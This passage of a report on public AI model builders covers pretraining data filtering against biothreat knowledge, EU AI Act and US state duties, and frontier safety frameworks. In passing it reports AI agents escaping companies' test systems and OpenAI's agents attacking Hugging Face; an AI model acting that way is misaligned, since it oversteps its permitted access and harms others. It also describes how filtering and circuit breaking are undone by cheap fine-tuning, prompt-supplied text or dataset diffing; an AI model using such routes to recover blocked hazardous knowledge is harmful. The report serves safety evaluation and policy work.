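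When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. When the options were shown, the weak-filter model kept half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing (9 of 18 points). Some of those 9 points may come from tricks for spotting likely answers, which the team could not remove completely. The filters had little effect on general ability. The weak-filter model had a higher general average than the unfiltered one, but almost all of the gain came from the benchmark LAMBADA, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

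The unfiltered model's score was also fairly low to begin with, at 52.8% on the full benchmark. The team tested other open models too, and Ai2's OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3%. This is a rare outside measurement of hazardous knowledge in a publicly built model, and it suggests that Ai2 would have more to filter out than EleutherAI did.

### How much further training the models withstood

To test whether the effect of the filtering would last, the team trained the models further on the papers about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

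The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. After a little further training, the circuit-broken model's score returned to the unfiltered level. Circuit breaking failed even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same training did not affect the filtered models' scores. This matters for public builders because many of their users fine-tune models for innocent purposes. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering withstood over ten times as much tampering as the safeguards added after training.

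Some descriptions overstate the result. In the University of Oxford's announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", which is inconsistent with the rising scores. In a post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues claim only "resistance" and expect that enough good data would defeat the filter.

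Computing power is not much of an obstacle to reversing this safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that doing so would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. The estimate may be slightly low, since the original runs did not close the gap, but O'Brien and colleagues agree that thousands of extra training steps cost very little.

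The researchers expect data to be the bottleneck for attackers instead. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. The filter therefore protects best against people who lack expertise and least against a state laboratory, which may not need the model's help. A builder who wants to filter a new subject also needs expert-labeled examples, which may cost a similar amount.

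### Dangerous information in the prompt

The model trained on filtered text lacks the removed facts but can still use them when they appear in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered model did little better than guessing without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it.

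This is the most serious weakness the team found, because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That argument is less convincing when the person can find a technical paper but cannot understand it, since language models are good at explaining difficult text.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the supplied text. But none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. The team also trained models on false documents about biological threats, hoping to teach them wrong answers. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

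O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. CSCS could give Swiss virologists this access if it hosted such a model.

### Losing useful science

The word list alone removed 8.42% of first-phase documents. When the team also required a classifier score of at least 0.5, only 0.94% were removed. By the classifier's estimate, about eight in nine of the documents removed by the word list were probably harmless.

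A random sample of the documents the weak filter removed included news about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a college basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. A model can do without these, but the sample also included papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, which would be a more serious loss if doctors might use the model.

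Average scores on general tests can hide this kind of damage. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), of EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, measured it more directly in *DETER*. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. They measured loss on exam questions, which rises when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. In the largest model, filtering raised this loss by 1.27 for medicine, the subject they meant to remove, and by 0.44 for biology, about a third as much. The loss for general subjects rose by 0.03.

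More selective methods may help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that concentrates the unwanted knowledge in a small set of parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer could then keep a complete version for trusted users.

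Language is another problem for public builders. EleutherAI trained its classifier only on English text, and the team suspects this caused errors on translation exercises. An English word list applied to Apertus's multilingual training data could miss a dangerous paper in Russian, and the model might then explain the paper in English.

### Attitudes and skills

Filtering seems to work much less well against bad behavior than against specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model whose developers had removed toxic and harmful text before training. Compared with an unfiltered version, it was only slightly more resistant to further training and was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. The researchers suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text. Apertus's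 toxicity filter is therefore unlikely to give lasting protection against bad behavior.

Skills such as hacking would probably be difficult to filter too, although the experiment didn't test this. A model learns to find errors in programs from ordinary programming text, which builders want to keep, and that skill also helps it find errors an attacker could exploit. A filter could remove published attack code, but a capable agent could look that up or work it out. EleutherAI's classifier was not meant to catch such material, and its training examples included papers on offensive cybersecurity labeled as text to keep.

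### Later tests of durability

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, tried filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The largest filtered models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting them in other proteins. Further training on the removed families restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 of computing.

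Wei, Che and colleagues had also found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) that biological models could sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly. These results matter for release decisions because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

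Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtering last longer by also training the model against some of the removed text. Simplified, the two kinds of training step are:

- ordinary step: new weights = weights − η × gradient of the loss on kept text
- suppression step: new weights = weights + c × η × gradient of the loss on removed text

The gradient shows how to change the weights to increase the loss, η sets the size of the change, and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary steps make the kept text easier for the model to predict. After every 50 of them, the researchers took one suppression step to make the removed text harder to predict.

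The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical text each model, with about a billion parameters, needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, the one with filtering plus a safeguard added after training needed 0.15 million, and the one with filtering plus suppression needed 2.09 million. The last figure is about twenty times the first but only about 0.01% of the model's training data.

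The result for filtering alone looks far worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and tested how well they predicted medical writing, a skill a model may partly relearn by picking up the style. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialist questions. The difference still suggests that the 300 million figure may not apply to filtering in general. None of these later studies repeats the original experiment on a larger language model.

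### Filtering and open data

Filtering requires control of the pretraining data. A university that fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models cannot change the data it was pretrained on, but Ai2 and the Apertus team can choose the data for their own models. They would also need to filter the data used in later training, because it could restore some of the knowledge the first filter removed. For Olmo, Ai2's model, that data includes answers from other companies' models.

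Fully open builders are also better able to show that a filter works. O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies report filtering without explaining what they removed or how much it helped, partly because they fear competitors and copyright lawsuits. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* describes a public set of 18 models, so outsiders can compare filtered and unfiltered versions.

But openness can also expose what the builder wanted to hide. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents as a precaution, yet they published their filtering code and had started from a public collection of web pages. Anyone with both the original collection and the filtered version can compare them to find the removed documents. This did little harm here, because the documents covered only stand-in knowledge and most were probably harmless. The problem grows as filters become more precise, because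 they remove less irrelevant text and the comparison then produces a short list of dangerous papers.

A builder could publish only the filter's error rates and the amount of text removed, and let a few vetted reviewers inspect the rest. This would work only if the original collection were private, so Ai2 and the Apertus team would have to give up some of their openness to keep the list secret.

Some developers have already released filtered models. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. EleutherAI has publicly released its filtered language models, but they are intended for research, are not tuned for chat, and are less capable than other open models of their size.

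Public builders could also filter more heavily for some uses than for others. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* quotes a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 at which the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why models for the public sector need to train on everything. A model that translates documents for a Swiss canton can probably do without virology papers, but one that helps university biologists needs them. A builder that releases a single model for both uses has to choose which to favor.

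## What the law asks of public builders: the EU AI Act and US frontier laws

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the EU AI Act requires documentation and a copyright policy, and builders who release under an open-source license can skip some of the documentation. The Act does not require most public builders to filter out dangerous text, train refusals or run a red team. Duties to test for severe risks and reduce them apply only to models in the systemic-risk class, which normally starts at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The California and New York frontier laws start at 10^26 FLOP.

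### Which models and builders the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Act defines such a model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test, under which a model that generates language normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind builders or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

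The rule of thumb for training compute puts BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens, at about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so it counts. The largest GPT-SW3 comes to about 7.7 × 10^22 if it made one pass through its 320 billion tokens, so it probably doesn't. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 2.4 trillion tokens. Apertus-8B is slightly larger and was trained on 15 trillion, so it counts too.

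The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Public bodies can be providers, as can builders outside the EU that charge nothing, such as Ai2 and the Swiss universities. When a consortium releases a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider.

Someone who modifies another builder's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Apertus-70B, that would be over 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The clinic from the BLOOM example could therefore fine-tune Apertus for its patients without taking on a provider's duties, although other rules may apply to its medical product.

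### Where the research exemption ends

Article 2 of the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university can therefore train a large model and study it in its own laboratory without having to submit any documents to the Commission, as long as it doesn't plan to release the model.

Publishing the weights makes a builder's legal position less certain. The European Commission gives a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and a free download can qualify. But the Act's definition also requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university that posts weights for other scientists could argue that its activity isn't commercial.

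The Commission's reasoning gives that argument some support. It raised the threshold from a lower figure to 10^23 after deciding that some of the smaller models it had looked at were unrepresentative, because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them purely for research. However, the Commission used this reasoning only to choose the threshold and did not exempt larger academic models.

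The Apertus team could hardly claim that research is its sole purpose, because EPFL invited commercial applications when it announced the model. The team doesn't appear to claim this, since its EU paperwork gives the date it placed version 1.5 on the EU market.

A research-only license helps show that a model is for research, but the Commission lists such terms among the restrictions that stop a license from counting as open source. If a regulator rejected the research argument, the builder would have to provide the full documentation. AI Sweden now uses these terms for one of its GPT-SW3 chat models. That model is probably too small for the duties to apply, but a larger one with the same terms could lose both the research and open-source exemptions.

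### What open-source builders are excused from

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
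| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs. The data summary follows a template from the Commission. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a builder that keeps training a released model must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change.

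Open-source builders must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy because, as the European Commission points out, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or how the builder dealt with copyright. That is true of a builder that releases only weights. A fully open builder such as Ai2 has already published far more about its data than the summary template requires, but it still has to complete the template.

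The exemption saves a fully open builder less work than one might expect. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the standard documentation form covers a model's technical properties, training, energy consumption and intended use. The Apertus and Olmo technical reports already contain much of this information. Builders outside the EU probably benefit more from not having to appoint a representative.

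To qualify, a builder must release the model under a license that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The builder must not charge for any of this, directly or indirectly. It must also publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model, including details of its capabilities and limitations.

### Three licenses under the Commission's guidelines

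The license tests in the guidelines do not name Apache 2.0, Apertus or BLOOM, so the answers below are inferences from the Commission's general rules.

#### Apache 2.0 alone

Plain Apache 2.0 should easily meet the European Commission's guidelines. It permits any use, and its conditions on redistribution mainly concern attribution and notices, which the Commission accepts. It also lets people release modified versions on closed commercial terms, as the Commission expects.

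Only one of the three conditions depends on the license. A university that licensed its weights under Apache 2.0 but offered them only on its own paid website would not meet the condition on charging.

#### Apache 2.0 with the Apertus use policy

The first Apertus policy forbids no uses, so the right to use the model seems safe. Access is the harder question, because the Commission wants it to be free of payment requirements and other restrictions, and downloaders had to accept an indemnity, a promise to cover the universities' legal costs. This is a condition that could become expensive, though it isn't a price, since most people will never pay anything under it. The Commission doesn't discuss indemnities.

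The download form is a bigger problem than the policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines, requiring personal data in exchange for access counts as charging, unless the builder uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing financially. If the Apertus team uses downloaders' email addresses and usernames to prove that they accepted the policy, or to announce new weights, that use is hard to describe as strictly for security.

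The Swiss team could answer that the Commission allows reasonable safety measures at the download stage, including checks on users' identity, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. This would be a good defense of a form meant to keep out malicious users, but it is weaker if anyone can complete the form with a throwaway email address.

Apertus therefore probably has an open-source license in the EU's sense but might still lose the exemption because its form is mandatory. The team could remove that risk by making the form optional. AI Sweden's first rule for GPT-SW3, which limited access to Nordic organizations, would have been much harder to defend.

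#### BLOOM's Responsible AI License

BLOOM's license is the hardest of the three to judge. The European Commission generally expects an open-source license to permit use for any purpose, but it lets builders add specific terms restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular groups.

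A license can therefore be open source under EU law but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Several of BLOOM's thirteen restrictions fit the Commission's description because they concern fundamental rights and describe fairly specific harms. They ban exploiting minors, discriminating against legally protected groups, and making fully automated decisions that damage people's rights.

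The medical clause, the justice and immigration clause, and the duty to label machine-written text look disproportionate because each also covers uses with no obvious significant risk, such as drafting a private email.

The duty to pass on the restrictions is probably acceptable, because the Commission allows a license to require the same or comparable terms when someone redistributes a model.

BLOOM's license, as written, probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. The Commission excludes a license if it fails to grant any one of the rights to access, use, modify or redistribute. A single disproportionate ban could remove the right to use, although the guidelines don't address that case directly. BigCode's later version is more likely to qualify because it narrowed all three of the clauses above.

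BigScience released BLOOM long before the AI Act's duties began, so its deadline for compliance is August 2, 2027. It wouldn't have to retrain the model to make up for decisions that it can no longer change, but it would have to disclose and justify the resulting gaps in compliance. It is unclear which of BigScience's many participants would write the documents. BigScience could also argue that it never supplied the model commercially.

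### How close Apertus is to the systemic-risk threshold

The Apertus team estimated its training compute by counting the operations in each part of the network. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Version 1.5 has the same basic architecture and brings the total to 17 trillion tokens, which gives:

6.74 × 10^24 × (17 / 15) ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

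At the same cost per token, the model would reach 10^25 FLOP at:

15 trillion × (10 / 6.74) ≈ 22.3 trillion tokens

Apertus 1.5 is therefore at about 76% of the threshold. If the team kept training the same weights, the model would cross the threshold after another 5.3 trillion tokens. A new version number wouldn't reset the count, because the European Commission treats all of a builder's further training as part of the same model.

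The result is a little higher than the rule of thumb gives, mainly because the team also counted attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the passage. It still leaves out some training that the Commission includes:

- **Later tuning.** The figure covers pretraining only, so supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning come on top.
- **Longer passages.** The team assumed passages of 4,096 tokens, but Apertus 1.5 can handle 262,144, and attention takes more work as passages get longer. By the team's formula, training on a token in a passage of that length takes about five and a half times as much computation.
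- **Generated training data.** The Commission counts the computation used to generate data for training, including samples the builder throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible. A builder that publishes its generated data therefore gets a lower total.
- **Parts from other models.** If a builder includes weights that already exist, for example to process images or sound, it has to add the computation that went into training them.

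Longer passages alone are unlikely to push Apertus 1.5 over the threshold. Closing the gap of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would take more than a trillion tokens at the maximum length. That is over half of the new tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter version, and builders usually save the longest passages for a short final phase of training.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If the true figure for Apertus 1.5 were 30% above this estimate, it would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The model is probably outside the systemic-risk class, but a slightly larger successor might not be. A similar model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 104 billion parameters. IFM's largest model has 375 billion parameters, and if it uses all of them for every token, it would reach the threshold with 4.4 trillion training tokens.

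The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the class if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### What a larger public model would face

Suppose the Swiss team planned to train the 70-billion-parameter model on a total of 25 trillion tokens and release it. The training would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The team would have to estimate this before starting the run and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the run would cross the threshold.

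The team could argue in the same notification that the model doesn't belong in the class. The Act reserves the class for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. An Apertus of this size would probably be far behind the best company models, so the team could make a good case with its benchmark scores. The team would have to supply the evidence, and the extra duties would apply while the Commission considered it.

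The team couldn't rely on its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission reasons that a model with dangerous capabilities still poses a risk that the builder must keep managing, even if refusals or a guard model currently block those capabilities.

Filtering the training data is harder to classify, and the guidelines do not settle the question. Filtering is a safeguard, but it also changes what the model knows, and the Commission invites builders to describe their data curation when they present evidence about capabilities. A team that had removed virology papers could reasonably argue that its model lacked virology capabilities, although the argument would not cover hacking or manipulation.

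If the Commission rejected the team's arguments, the team would lose the open-source exemption. It would then have to provide all the documentation, appoint an EU representative, and evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

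#### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to builders of systemic-risk models, although others may sign up to it.

Under that chapter, a builder writes a safety framework explaining how it will identify severe risks and how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. By the time of release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report with the results and its reasons. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the final text describes these frameworks in less detail than earlier drafts and relies more on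 general principles, so a university would have to work out much of the method itself.

After release, the Code requires the builder to monitor the model and report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days for a death. The Code also requires strong protection against theft of the weights, but this duty ends when the builder publishes them. The duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

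A builder can refuse to sign the Code and show compliance in another way. The European Commission then expects the builder to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that the builder may receive more requests for information and for access to test the model.

### Apertus's EU paperwork

The Apertus 1.5 download page links to Swiss AI's EU documentation. The main document is the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which follows the Commission's template. It lists the institute as the provider, so the Commission can deal with one body rather than with each of the three institutions behind Apertus. It gives July 14, 2026, as the date the model entered the EU market, ten days before the public release.

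The team lists each of its large public datasets with its license and links to a complete list of the pretraining data. It reports no private datasets, commercial licensing deals or data from users' conversations. It used crawlers and generated some training data, but does not name the crawlers or describe the generated data in the summary.

The space for an EU representative contains no name. The Swiss builders are outside the EU and would normally need a representative, so they are probably relying on the open-source exemption. If the Commission decided that the download form disqualified them from that exemption, the missing representative would be the most obvious breach.

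The summary also shows that the team may miss some opt-outs made after collection. The team respects opt-outs in a site's settings when it collects the data. It also removes websites retroactively, but the list it uses is still from January 2025, while its newest data is from April 2026. A site that allowed crawlers in March 2025 and blocked them six months later could therefore remain in the data.

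The institute has not signed the Code of Practice, but it links to its own document of the same name, which contains its copyright policy. Publishing such a document is voluntary and doesn't bring the benefits of signing, such as having the Commission focus its checks on whether the builder follows the Code.

The AI Accountability Lab (2026) gave the public summary of training content for the first Apertus release 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the highest scores in its initial assessment. It deducted a few points for irrelevant information. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a method for grading these summaries, and researchers at Trinity College Dublin have applied it to the 80 they found, according to the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The grades measure how well a builder describes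 its data, not whether it used the data lawfully or whether the model is safe.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish violations during the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a builder to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a nonprofit with almost no income could in theory be fined up to €15 million. The Commission must consider the circumstances, and it would have little reason to fine a university that much.

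The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and some of these went to developers of the most advanced models.

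The other set matters more for public builders. It went to more than 30 AI companies that hadn't published detailed training-data summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Publishing these summaries is one of the two duties that open-source builders still have, so an open-source license won't protect a university that ignores it. Mondaq describes the recipients as companies, and there is no sign that the AI Office has pursued a university or nonprofit.

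The requests also show what the AI Office expects builders to have done already. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, lists four steps: checking whether a model is general-purpose or carries systemic risk, writing the documentation, appointing a representative, and either signing the Code or complying by other means. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on others' models. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model could use the last channel to report missing information.

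Most of the pressure since then has been on frontier developers. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, after agents had escaped from companies' test systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many such incidents had happened and what the companies had changed. He also covers an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests the Commission had not yet taken those steps by late November.

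A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. None of the changes that Help Net Security lists affects the open-source exemption or the 10^25 threshold.

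The delay matters to organizations that use public models. A Swiss company that sells an Apertus-based hiring tool in the EU has until late 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, while the Apertus team's duties already apply.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Stricter duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

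SB 53 has no general exemption for universities, but its thresholds currently have much the same effect. Apertus 1.5 used less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations set as the computation threshold, and would have to train on over 200 trillion tokens to reach it. Ai2 is also far below the $500 million revenue threshold. Even if the whole $152 million award to its project counted as one year's revenue, it would be less than a third of that amount.

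California sets one threshold for compute and another for revenue. A publicly funded consortium that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish information and report incidents, whatever its revenue. It would need a safety framework only if its revenue was also very high.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on training compute and exempted accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. Later amendments replaced the spending test with size limits like California's. The university exemption wouldn't cover Ai2, which is not a college, and a university that offered its model as a commercial service might not qualify either.

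Illinois's SB 315 may set different thresholds and exemptions from California's and New York's laws, so a builder would have to check it separately.

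## Whether public builders can and should meet frontier safety standards

Under a frontier safety framework, a developer tests whether a model has dangerous abilities and adds safeguards if it does. A public builder can do the testing, but many of the safeguards depend on keeping the weights private, so it can't apply them to a model that anyone can download. For most of today's public models, the testing matters more than the safeguards, since the frameworks require little extra for a model that stays below their danger levels.

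### What the companies have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve safety frameworks, all from companies. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models and some form of oversight. Eleven include protection of the model weights, nine define capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven include a plan for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, without which the tests can miss dangerous abilities.

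A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would call for stronger safeguards. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Ability | OpenAI's "High" level | Google DeepMind's critical level | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps novices with basic technical training create known threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic weapons |
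| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |

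OpenAI also has a Critical level. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High or Critical level, and also during development for Critical models.

OpenAI estimates what a determined attacker could get from a model by testing a version that almost never refuses and has the best available tools. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model before testing. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after release.

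Companies have promised less about outside evaluators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to test its Astra model's cyber abilities before deployment. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report in two cases. The first is when a model has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge the risk. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives the reports along with the board, asks for a review. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for still relying on internal judgment.

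To protect weights from theft, Google recommends a security level that may include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an attack at any hour. It recommends stronger protection for models that could automate AI research.

Safeguards against misuse mostly run on the company's own servers. Anthropic's log of policy revisions (2026) includes a 2024 plan for four layers of protection: limits on who gets access, real-time filters on prompts and answers, slower analysis of the answers afterwards, and rapid fixes for new jailbreaks. OpenAI has since expanded monitoring of its own models' behavior with a system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

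Companies also reserve the right to delay development. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

#### Voluntary and often revised

Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework". California and the EU now require the largest developers to follow parts of this practice, but the companies set their own thresholds and can change them.

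The most disputed change is to when Anthropic would hold back a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it can't show that it has contained the risk, but only while it has a clear lead. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

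GovAI, a research group on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points can be true. A public builder that copied Anthropic's 2025 policy today would be promising more than Anthropic now does.

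The other frameworks are changing too. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions published since May 2024. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its stated aspiration is for this documentation to become a full safety case, the kind of structured argument used in aviation and nuclear power.

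### Which promises a public builder can keep

| Practice | If the builder publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Write down capability thresholds | Possible |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Possible, with fine-tuning included |
| Use outside evaluators | Possible before and after release |
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible only before release |
| Delay or cancel the release | Possible only before release |
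| Train the model to refuse | Possible before release, but users can undo it |
| Reserve dangerous abilities for trusted users | Impossible if the public weights contain them |
| Monitor use and close accounts | Impossible for downloaded copies |
| Repair or withdraw the model everywhere | Impossible |

The importance of the last four rows depends on what the model can do. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk and needs no special safeguards for severe harm. A builder that tested such a model properly could publish its weights and still meet Google's rules.

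The same frameworks make open release very hard to justify for models above a threshold. OpenAI gives three arguments a developer might make for releasing a model despite the danger of malicious users: the model reliably refuses to help them, monitoring would catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these holds for published weights. Google says that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard built into the model.

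Google can waive its recommended protection of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. But for misuse, it must separately find the remaining risk of harm acceptable, which is difficult if users can switch off the safeguards. The most likely justification would be that people can already download an equally capable model.

Builders who intend to publish a model's weights still have a reason to guard them before release, because doing so keeps open the option of not publishing. If someone steals the weights in March and tests in April show that the model helps people make weapons, canceling the release accomplishes little.

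A public builder should also leave a larger margin for error than a company that keeps its weights private. If Google underestimates a model it hosts, it can add filters later, but a public builder can't do this for weights it has already published. Google sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches a critical level, and a public builder could treat such a threshold as its limit for publishing weights.

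The thresholds for AI research would need rewriting for public builders. OpenAI and Anthropic define theirs partly by how much a model helps or replaces their own researchers, which a university can't measure. Google may judge its own models partly by how much they speed up its work, on the assumption that no outsider will put much more effort into AI research than Google does. A small public team can't assume this, because a large company could take the published model and get far more research out of it than the team had managed in testing.

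### Staff, money and specialist tests

Screening is the step that takes the fewest resources. Google decides whether a non-frontier model needs a full assessment by looking at its size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may also run short automated versions of its danger tests. Any public builder with a team that runs benchmarks could do the same.

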